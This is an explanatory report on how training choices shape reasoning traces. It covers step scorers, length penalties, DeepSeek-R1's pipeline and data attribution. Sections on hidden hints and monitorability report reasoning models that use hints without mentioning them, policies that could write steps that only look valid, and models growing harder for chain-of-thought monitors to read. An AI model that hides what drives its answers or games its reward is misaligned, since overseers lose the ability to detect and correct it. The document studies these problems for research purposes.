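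The developers of Math-Shepherd, a public step scorer, used a cheaper method that judges a step by what follows it. They cut a solution off after step $t$, had a model write $N$ continuations, and counted how many reached the right answer:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{N}$$

Suppose a trace for the pencil problem has three steps: "150 divided by 12 is 12.5", "so 12 packs", and "Wait, 12 packs hold only 144, so 13". If 7 of 8 continuations succeed after the first step, 2 of 8 after the second and all 8 after the third, the estimates are 0.875, 0.25 and 1. The second step is wrong but gets some credit because the model sometimes recovers from it. A common variant labels a step correct if any continuation succeeds, so it would label this step correct. The method therefore measures the chance of success after a step, which doesn't always reflect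 whether the step is valid.

The developer then trains a process reward model on the labels to score the steps of new traces. How the developer combines these scores can also affect a trace's length. If every step scores 0.95, multiplying the scores favors short traces (0.60 for ten steps, 0.36 for twenty), while adding them favors long ones (9.5 for ten, 19 for twenty). A developer can avoid both effects by rewarding each step with the change in the estimate, $\hat v_t - \hat v_{t-1}$. These changes add up to the last estimate minus the first, so extra steps that don't raise the estimate add nothing to the total reward.

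### Early results with process rewards

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. On grade-school problems, both kinds led to similar numbers of wrong answers. Getting the working right as well required either step labels or a reward model whose scores resembled them. At best, the error rate for final answers fell from 16.8 to 12.7 percent, and the share of correct answers with faulty working fell from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

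In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions generated by a single language model. Its picks were correct for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for a majority vote. Those 500 problems became the MATH-500 benchmark.

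The second study did not train a policy on the step scores, so no model could adapt its solutions to the scorer's mistakes. A step reward improved the small models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained on synthetic arithmetic, but a program could identify every required step in those problems. For most real problems, developers have only a learned scorer.

### What step scorers respond to

*EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public step scorers on 4,687 mathematical solutions, edited in ways that should not have changed whether the steps were correct. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to where a step appeared, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to added steps. The most accurate scorer on ordinary solutions was not necessarily the most reliable on edited ones.

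*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two scorers reliably ignored surface changes but missed serious faults in logic. The Qwen scorer did not penalize steps that belonged to a different question, though it partly detected invented reasoning. The Skywork scorer had the opposite weakness. The paper suggests the scorers may mainly detect a fluent style of reasoning. Each scorer caught some of the faults, so they must measure more than style, but a policy trained on their scores could still learn to write steps that only look valid.

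The *Survey* warns that policies can also earn step rewards with wordy, empty steps. Its evidence is that token length varies more at the step level (standard deviation 71.7) than at the whole-solution level (50.6). This is weak evidence because variation in length doesn't show whether the extra words are empty.

### How a length penalty changes the ranking

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, so many developers add a length term to the outcome reward. As *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes, a developer can cut traces off at a fixed limit, apply a penalty that grows once a trace passes a threshold, or compare each response with the shortest and longest in its GRPO group. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a version of the group comparison for its Kimi k1.5 model. It gives a response of length $L_i$ the value

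$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

The length score $\lambda_i$ is +0.5 for the shortest response and −0.5 for the longest. With a weight $w$ on length, a correct response gets a reward of $1 + w\lambda_i$. A wrong one gets $w \min(0, \lambda_i)$, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

Suppose two of eight responses to the pencil problem are correct, one with 100 tokens and one with 900, and the six wrong ones have 500 tokens each. With a weight of 0.2, GRPO gives these advantages:

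| Response | Reward, no length term | Advantage, no length term | Reward with length term | Advantage with length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | +1.73 | 1.1 | +1.95 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | 1 | +1.73 | 0.9 | +1.49 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.57 |

The short correct answer now ranks above the long one, but training still reinforces both. The effect is stronger on an easy problem. If all eight responses are correct, four with 100 tokens and four with 900, the rewards are 1.1 and 0.9 and the advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the long correct answers less likely. Without the length term, this group would provide no signal.

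The same trade-off applies to checking. The push toward a habit was $c(1-c)(a_1 - a_0)$, where $c$ is the share of responses with the habit and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the accuracies with and without it. If the extra tokens cost an average of $d$ units of reward, the push becomes

$$c\,(1-c)\,(a_1 - a_0 - d)$$

If 20 percent of responses include a check, accuracy is 60 percent with a check and 20 percent without, and the penalty is 0.1, the push toward checking is still positive, at 0.048. Once accuracy reaches 98 percent with a check and 95 percent without, the push is −0.005 with a penalty of 0.06 and −0.011 with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty can therefore remove checks that still prevent some errors, if the reward gained from preventing them is smaller than the penalty.

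### Accuracy and redundant checking

Length penalties can shorten responses with little loss of accuracy. *Correct, Concise and Complete* used an adaptive penalty that reduced redundant checking and made models less likely to continue after reaching a correct answer. The training problems were all mathematical, but responses also became shorter on science, programming and other tasks, with minimal loss of accuracy.

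*APR* (2026) argues that penalties on total length treat redundant and necessary passages alike, even when the penalties are adjusted for a problem's difficulty. It proposes penalizing redundancy within the trace instead.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) offers some support for a finer distinction. It examines 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems, with the same model scoring each line for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. Correct traces usually backtracked too, and often did so earlier. On the 2024 problems, the first clear backtrack came after about 2,000 words in the median correct trace and 3,000 in the median wrong one. Wrong traces then kept backtracking, averaging about 4.7 clusters of backtracks, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 in correct traces.

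Hard problems may cause both errors and backtracking, so these averages do not show that late backtracking caused the wrong answers. They do show why penalizing every "Wait" would be crude. A cutoff on total length is also crude. Keeping only traces under 12,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2 to 80.6 percent, but an 8,000-word limit lowered it to 71.9 percent. The researchers applied these limits to finished traces, and a model trained under a limit might learn to write differently.

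### When reasoning collapses

Length penalties can also make training fail. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) calls a run collapsed if traces become very short (under 500 tokens on MATH-500, for example) and accuracy stays at least 5 percent below its peak for 200 steps or more. The experiments rewarded brevity in correct answers with a weight of 0.3 and penalized length in wrong answers with several different weights. Every nonzero penalty led to collapse, including the one with a weight of 0.01, where it happened by step 800.

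The way GRPO standardizes rewards may explain why the size of the penalty mattered so little. In a group of eight wrong responses, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 3,000, a penalty of 0.01 times the fraction of a 4,000-token limit used would be 0.0025 for the shorter responses and 0.0075 for the longer ones. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.0025, so the shorter responses get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. A weight of 0.10 would produce the same advantages. On problems the model can't solve, training would then teach it only to write shorter wrong responses.

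Collapse isn't inevitable, since Moonshot also penalized long wrong answers when it trained Kimi k1.5, though with a different algorithm.

Traces can shrink even without a length penalty. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) trained models to assign labels that depend on judgment. After about 70 steps, a Qwen model's traces began to shrink toward nothing, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. Changing the training algorithm did not fix this, while a Mistral model improved consistently. If the formula for checking is applied to reasoning itself, $a_1 - a_0$ was zero or negative for the Qwen model, so the reward did not favor reasoning.

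### Hints that traces leave out

A trace that training has not shortened can still omit what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its trace acknowledged using the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

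Across six kinds of hint, the hint was acknowledged in 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers also measured faithfulness during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming with outcome rewards. It rose at first, then leveled off at 28 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 20 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to use the hints on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of six settings its traces mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

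Hint tests have a weakness, because some responses would have reached the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model gives that answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 50 of 100 runs with it. At least 30 of those 50 answers then depended on the hint, but nobody can tell which 30. If 25 of the 50 traces reveal the hint's influence, all 25 might be among the 30, or only 5 might be. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, derive these limits in general. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates of the hinted answer without and with the hint, $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, and $D$ is the share of hinted answers whose traces reveal the influence, then the detection rate $r_c$ for answers the hint caused satisfies

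$$\max\left\{0,\; \frac{D + R - 1}{R}\right\} \;\le\; r_c \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\; \frac{D}{R}\right\}$$

In the example, the true rate could be anywhere from 17 to 83 percent. The range narrows to a single value if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so the most informative tests use hints that point to wrong answers the model is unlikely to give on its own.

### Monitorability at different training stages

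Many recent studies measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace, usually another model, can predict some property of the behavior of the model that wrote it. A trace can be useful for this without faithfully describing how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured monitorability in 24 test environments of three types. The first type adds a hint or other change, and the monitor tries to detect its influence. The second uses problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor tries to identify which one the model followed. In the third, the monitor tries to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

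The main score is the share of true cases that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80 percent of the true cases and clears 90 percent of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none.

For monitoring, reading traces worked much better than reading only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little, though two runs can't show what much longer training would do. Some behaviors remained hard to detect, such as reasoning about whether to agree with a user on moral questions.

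OpenAI also trained models of different sizes. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its traces were more informative, but it used more compute to answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that the early rise depends on the training problems. They trained two small reasoning models with GRPO, rewarding only accuracy and format. The table gives the average change in the monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1.

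| Training problems | Gain by the best point in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Scores are noisy, so choosing the best early point somewhat exaggerates the early gains. Even so, instruction-following problems helped in several comparisons. Adding a final stage of them raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.42 to 0.57, though that model also trained for longer.

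Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance. Gains in monitorability mainly accompanied less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. The answers did not depend more strongly on the traces, so RLVR can make a trace more informative about a hint without increasing the trace's influence on the answer.

### Training traces to be more informative

Length penalties tend to have the opposite effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that took account of correctness. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The geometric mean of the two ratings fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and 3.480 after 200 on difficult GPQA questions, and from 3.869 to 3.628 over the 200 steps on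 AIME. These losses are modest, but the penalty was removing some of what a reader would need.

They then trained the shortened model with a reward for traces that carry information about the output. The model writes several traces for each prompt, each followed by an output. Let $p_i$ be the probability of output $i$ after its own trace, $\bar p_i$ the average of its probabilities after each of the traces, and $T_i$ its length in tokens. Trace $i$ then earns

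$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$

Suppose the output is the single token "13", which has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.3 after each of three other traces. The average is 0.45, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.45) = \log 2$, or about 0.69. If its own trace made "13" no more likely than the other traces did, the reward would be zero. The researchers also limited how much the outputs following a given trace could change, to discourage the model from inventing a private code.

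This training recovered 56 percent of the average loss on GPQA while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. On AIME it recovered only 24 percent. The judge's ratings alone can't establish faithfulness, and Fu and colleagues point out that the reward may encourage the model to include information unrelated to the behavior a monitor is meant to detect.

Fu and colleagues instead trained models to describe the influence of hints and other added information. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, reinforcement learning, and teacher feedback on the student's own responses all generally raised monitorability scores. But for one model and type of hint, the score based on the upper limit for detection rose by 12.45 points while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.22, so the true rate could have moved either way.

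Some developers reward legibility directly, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language. But penalizing a trace's content can change the text without changing the model's behavior. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a small Google training run in which this happened.

### Control over the trace and reasoning without one

Monitoring also depends on whether a model can alter its trace on request, which researchers call controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that current models were surprisingly bad at this, which suggests they might also struggle to hide their reasoning. Controllability increased somewhat with model size but fell with more post-training and longer reasoning.

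In November, the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. This and the earlier finding can both be true, since post-training covers many kinds of data and reward, but the earlier one no longer supports a general expectation that more training reduces control.

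Wang, Low and colleagues also measured how well models reason without writing a trace, and found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining did better. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this relationship. Pretraining lowers perplexity, so ordinary progress in pretraining may reduce how much a model needs to write down. Wang, Low and colleagues call control and reasoning without a trace imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

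Architecture matters too, because it determines how much computation a model can do before writing each token. Recurrent depth is a design that passes the model's internal activations through the same layers several times, allowing more reasoning between tokens. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean it still has to write down much of its reasoning. OpenAI's standard tests did find Astra's traces less revealing of misbehavior than those of earlier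 models, but this could be due to its architecture, changes in training, or both.

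## DeepSeek-R1 as a documented case

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and has documented it much more fully than OpenAI has documented Astra. DeepSeek first described R1 in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September 2025 it published a revised paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with long supplementary information. Newer models have since overtaken R1, but its history shows how data, annotators and rewards each changed one model's reasoning traces.

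DeepSeek started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. To make R1, it started again from the base model and added edited examples, more fine-tuning and preference rewards to the training.

### R1-Zero's template and rewards

R1-Zero's prompt template described a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers, with each part in its own tags. The developers left out any instruction to reflect or use a particular strategy because they wanted to see what reinforcement learning would produce without one. The template still specified reasoning before the answer, so that step did not have to emerge from training.

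Training used GRPO with two rewards. The accuracy reward checked the final answer with fixed rules or ran the model's code against tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. Neither reward scored the content of the reasoning. The developers avoided learned reward models because the model being trained might exploit their errors. They tried process rewards while developing R1, but decided that the benefits did not justify the extra computing. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically, so the model practiced mathematics that ends in a short answer.

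R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent according to the preprint, and the *Nature* supplement gives a final score of 77.9 percent. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. On 500 competition problems, Liu and colleagues found that correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while wrong ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206.

Correct and wrong responses therefore both became about eight times longer. GRPO's length bias should mainly lengthen wrong ones, which suggests that it was not the only cause. But R1-Zero also solved harder problems than the base model could, and those tend to need longer solutions. It is unclear how much the bias contributed, because the formula DeepSeek published treats each response as a unit and does not show how the training code divided the update among tokens. The KL penalty may also have mattered.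 PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, which the developers think discourages long responses, while GRPO puts it directly in the loss.

DeepSeek also counted how often R1-Zero used ten words that three experts associated with reflection, including "wait", "verify", "but" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. Since this was a count and not a rate per thousand words, longer responses alone could explain the rise. "Wait" followed a more distinctive pattern. R1-Zero used it almost never early in training, occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more often after step 8,000.

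R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and often mixed languages. The developers suggest that the mixing came from the base model's training text, which is mostly Chinese and English. The accuracy reward did not discourage mixing, since a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the working was in.

### Editing the starting examples for R1

To make R1's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long traces, a stage it calls a cold start. R1-Zero generated several traces for each prompt, and the developers kept those that reached the right answer in a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them, using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results.

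DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chat model, also refined the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. R1-Zero gave only a final answer after its trace, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short solution to follow the trace. For very easy sums, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the trace as well, imitating an example that begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4."

The developers preferred traces that began by making sense of the problem and then reasoned in detail, with reflection and verification. They also wanted traces written in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 wrote "I" more often. The developers describe their motivation as "primarily product-driven", because users found such traces more intuitive and engaging. The earlier preprint justified the starting examples by citing stability, readability and better performance, and did not mention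 the first person.

Some of the reflection in these examples came from R1-Zero, and some may have come from the people and models that edited them. Either way, R1 already tended to reflect when reinforcement learning began, and its developers had selected for that tendency.

### Paying for one language

Mixed languages returned during R1's reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

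$$R = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

Under this formula, a correct answer to the pencil problem gets a reward of 2 if the trace is entirely in English, 1.9 if a tenth of the words are Chinese, and 1 if it is entirely in Chinese. A wrong answer with a trace entirely in English also gets 1. If all the responses in a GRPO group are correct, only their language scores can differ, so the model learns only about language from that group.

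DeepSeek tested how the language-consistency reward affected performance on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had distilled from R1. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores fell slightly. The developers accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable traces. Because the test used the smaller model, the effect on R1's own scores could have been larger or smaller.

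### A second round of examples and preferences

After this stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples. It kept only correct responses and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples on subjects such as writing and factual questions. For some of these, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a trace to go before the answer. Its instructions were to use short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and to start each trace by considering what the user needed, including unstated needs. The developers call these traces artificial and report that they helped the model interpret requests more precisely.

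DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on the full set of about 800,000 examples and used the same set to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, while the same Qwen base model scored 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without the examples. Other developers, including the Allen Institute, have trained on R1's traces, so DeepSeek's stylistic choices have influenced models it did not build.

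The last stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning problems with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness reward applied only to the final summary, to limit its interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward applied to the whole response, so this stage scored the visible reasoning directly with a preference-based reward.

The supplement includes a prompt for a judge model to compare two responses for helpfulness, relevance and conciseness, which suggests that a model supplied at least some of the preferences. DeepSeek also reports a run in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

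The table compares the two finished models on six benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (wins in comparisons judged by a model) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

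The extra stages barely changed the mathematics scores, and the science score fell. The largest gains were in following instructions and winning pairwise comparisons. Programming also improved considerably, so the extra training improved more than the writing style. Because the table compares complete pipelines, it cannot show how much the conversational style contributed to any of these gains.

### What the first-person style tells a reader

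When describing the starting examples, the developers acknowledge that first-person traces may lead users to trust the model too much. They state that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate human-like intelligence or an inherent ability to solve problems autonomously. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team also toned down anthropomorphic descriptions in response to peer review.

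Suppose R1 writes, "Hmm, 12 packs hold only 144 pencils, so I need 13." A reader can check the arithmetic, and writing it down may have helped the model reach the answer. But DeepSeek chose the style that includes "Hmm" and "I" partly because users liked it, so these words are poor evidence that the model felt unsure or that anything like a person was thinking.

The editing also affects faithfulness. Annotators and models rewrote R1-Zero's traces after it had reached its answers, so the edited traces were not exact records of how it got there. R1 learned to write in the style of the edited traces. Reinforcement learning then rewarded traces that led to correct answers, which could make the text useful to the model, but no reward depended on whether a trace matched how the model reached its answer.

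In the same document, the developers argue that a model can "autonomously develop advanced reasoning strategies" through reinforcement learning. Their statement about heuristics is consistent with this only if it mainly concerns the style of R1's traces. It does not establish that the reasoning in those traces has no effect on R1's answers.

Stock words such as "wait" can still carry information. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 models partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, one model soon wrote "wait" in 47.1 percent of cases with an error and 19.9 percent without one. Afterward, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. The trained model flagged more errors but also gave more false alarms, so a reader would need to test each model separately to know how reliably "wait" signals an error.

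### The "aha moment"

In the preprint's best-known passage, an intermediate version of R1-Zero was partway through an algebra problem when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began again. The developers presented this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its approach through reinforcement learning, without being taught to.

But Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained. R1-Zero reflected more often, but one of the base model's responses included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The researchers left "wait" out of their keyword counts because it produced too many false matches, so this example shows only that the base model sometimes wrote the word.

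*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found similar behavior in other models during pretraining. When researchers gave a model faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,", it could recognize and correct the mistake. This shows that pretraining can teach a model to reconsider when prompted, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

DeepSeek's description of its pretraining data also weakens the claim of spontaneous emergence. The company says it did not intentionally add synthetic text, but some web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The developers conclude that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". In replies to the paper's referees, they denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models.

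As further evidence, the DeepSeek-R1 paper reports an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This makes it unlikely that the gain depended on traces from OpenAI's reasoning models. But the scores measure accuracy, not reflection, and the base model could have learned to check its work from older text.

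Kou and colleagues tested the origin of "wait" more directly by comparing models before and after training. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 began using it. In Olmo 3, the word became common during mid-training. The released reinforcement learning recipe then raised its rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens, but Kou and colleagues' own recipe, applied to the same base, did not raise it.

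These results make it likely but not certain that R1-Zero's training amplified a habit the base model already had. The reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues studied used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and their own runs lasted only 400 steps. R1-Zero started from a much larger model, and its use of "wait" did not surge until after step 8,000.

The preprint correctly states that no reward or instruction required R1-Zero to reconsider its work. It also suggests that reinforcement learning created the ability to do so, which the evidence does not establish. The dramatic wording of the "aha moment" is even weaker evidence of a new ability, since the base model had already written "Aha!" in the middle of a solution.

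### What DeepSeek did not release

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the six distilled models, which made Liu and colleagues' comparison possible. It also released code for running the models and a sample of data, but not the full training data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an early study of R1's reasoning, noted that the problems used to train R1-Zero came from unknown sources. The supplementary information later gave the subjects and approximate numbers of these problems, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, and named some programming websites.

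The released materials also omit the training code and the three intermediate versions of R1 whose scores appear in the supplement. The account of how the reasoning traces were rewritten does not include the number of annotators, their full instructions, or examples of a trace before and after editing. Outsiders can compare R1-Zero with R1, but they cannot measure how much reflection the annotators added or retrain the model on unedited traces to see what the editing changed.

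## How the effect of a training choice is measured

Comparing R1-Zero with R1 measures the effect of many training choices at once. To measure the effect of a single choice, researchers need to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had changed only that choice. They can only approximate this, and some study designs come much closer than others.

### From comparing models to controlling the data

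Comparing finished models gives the weakest evidence. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) tested released models on inferences where formal logic and everyday judgment can disagree. For example, inferring "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" is valid in classical logic but sounds absurd. Reasoning models nearly always accepted such inferences, while non-reasoning models told to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgment.

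The researchers attribute the difference to limitations in post-training. Two of the models they tested, Olmo 3.1 Think and Instruct, share a base model, so pretraining can't explain the gap between them. But they differ in fine-tuning examples, preference data and reinforcement learning. The test settings may also have contributed, because the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0 for non-reasoning models and left it at the default for reasoning models. The results can help someone choose a model, but they can't show which training step caused the difference.

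Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and comparing them can show when a behavior appeared. Kou and colleagues used this method to trace Olmo 3's use of "wait" to mid-training. But mid-training introduced many kinds of text together, so the comparison can't show which documents were responsible. The measured size of a change can also depend on the sampling settings. During reinforcement learning, the rate of "wait" rose about 2.5-fold between two checkpoints sampled at a temperature of 1.0, but 15-fold between the same checkpoints sampled at 0.6.

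Changing one ingredient and retraining supports a much stronger causal claim, as in the experiment that replaced "okay" with "chicken". But changing one ingredient often changes another. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn more from traces that keep reflecting after they reach an answer. They built six training sets by cutting correct traces off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two models on each set. They limited every set to 28 million tokens so that longer traces wouldn't provide more text. As a result, the number of questions differed, from 6,754 in the set with the least reflection to 3,405 in the set with the most.

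Models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 percentage points more accurate on average, despite having fewer questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

A control experiment can test whether something other the training choice being studied caused an effect. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces full of "Wait", and reinforcement learning then removed the word completely. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so the word might have disappeared because training favored shorter responses. When they repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, "Wait" still almost vanished, so the length limit is an unlikely cause.

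Training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the initial weights and the batches vary (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*). A single run of each version therefore can't separate the effect of an ingredient from this variation.

Synthetic worlds, such as the arithmetic stories that Zhang, Neubig and Yue generated, offer the most control because no unknown training text could explain the results. But those results may not carry over to frontier models.

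### Estimating the influence of a document

The direct way to measure one document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computing. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from an already trained model.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used them to ask whether models solve problems by retrieving answers from pretraining text or by applying methods they learned from it. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. For each document $x$, they estimated how the log-probability $f$ of a response would change if training gave the document slightly more weight:

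$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

The last term measures how the loss on the document changes with the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far extra weight on the document would move the parameters. The first term converts that movement into a change in the response's log-probability.

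Suppose a model has only one parameter, and raising it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 0.4. If the training loss has a curvature of 2, extra weight on the document raises the parameter at a rate of 0.4/2, or 0.2. If the response's log-probability rises at a rate of 0.5 as the parameter rises, the influence is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. A positive influence means the document makes the response more likely.

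The scores suggested that the models relied on methods for calculations. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, while most factual questions depended on different documents. One page of exercises on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

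Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer:

| Model | Factual questions with answer found, % | Reasoning questions with answer found, % |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55 | 7.4 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30 | 0 |

One possible explanation is that answers to the reasoning questions were rarer in the sample. The researchers found answers to individual steps in documents with little influence, which counts against this explanation. But for the smaller model, 9 of the 43 documents they found with such answers ranked in the top 0.02 percent by influence, compared with 35 of 73 documents that answered factual questions, so the contrast is less absolute than it appears in the table. The sample could also have missed rare documents that had a large influence.

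The method involves many approximations. It accounts for only small changes in a document's weight, treats the layers of the model as independent, and leaves out the attention parameters. Ruis and colleagues also ignored the effect of fine-tuning, although fine-tuned versions of the models generated the responses.

To check the scores, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed some and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy averaged 38 percent when they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and 57 percent when they removed 2,000 at random. Removing examples chosen by a simpler method that ignores curvature gave 43 percent. This is good evidence that the scores identify useful fine-tuning examples, but the researchers did not have the resources to repeat the test on pretraining data.

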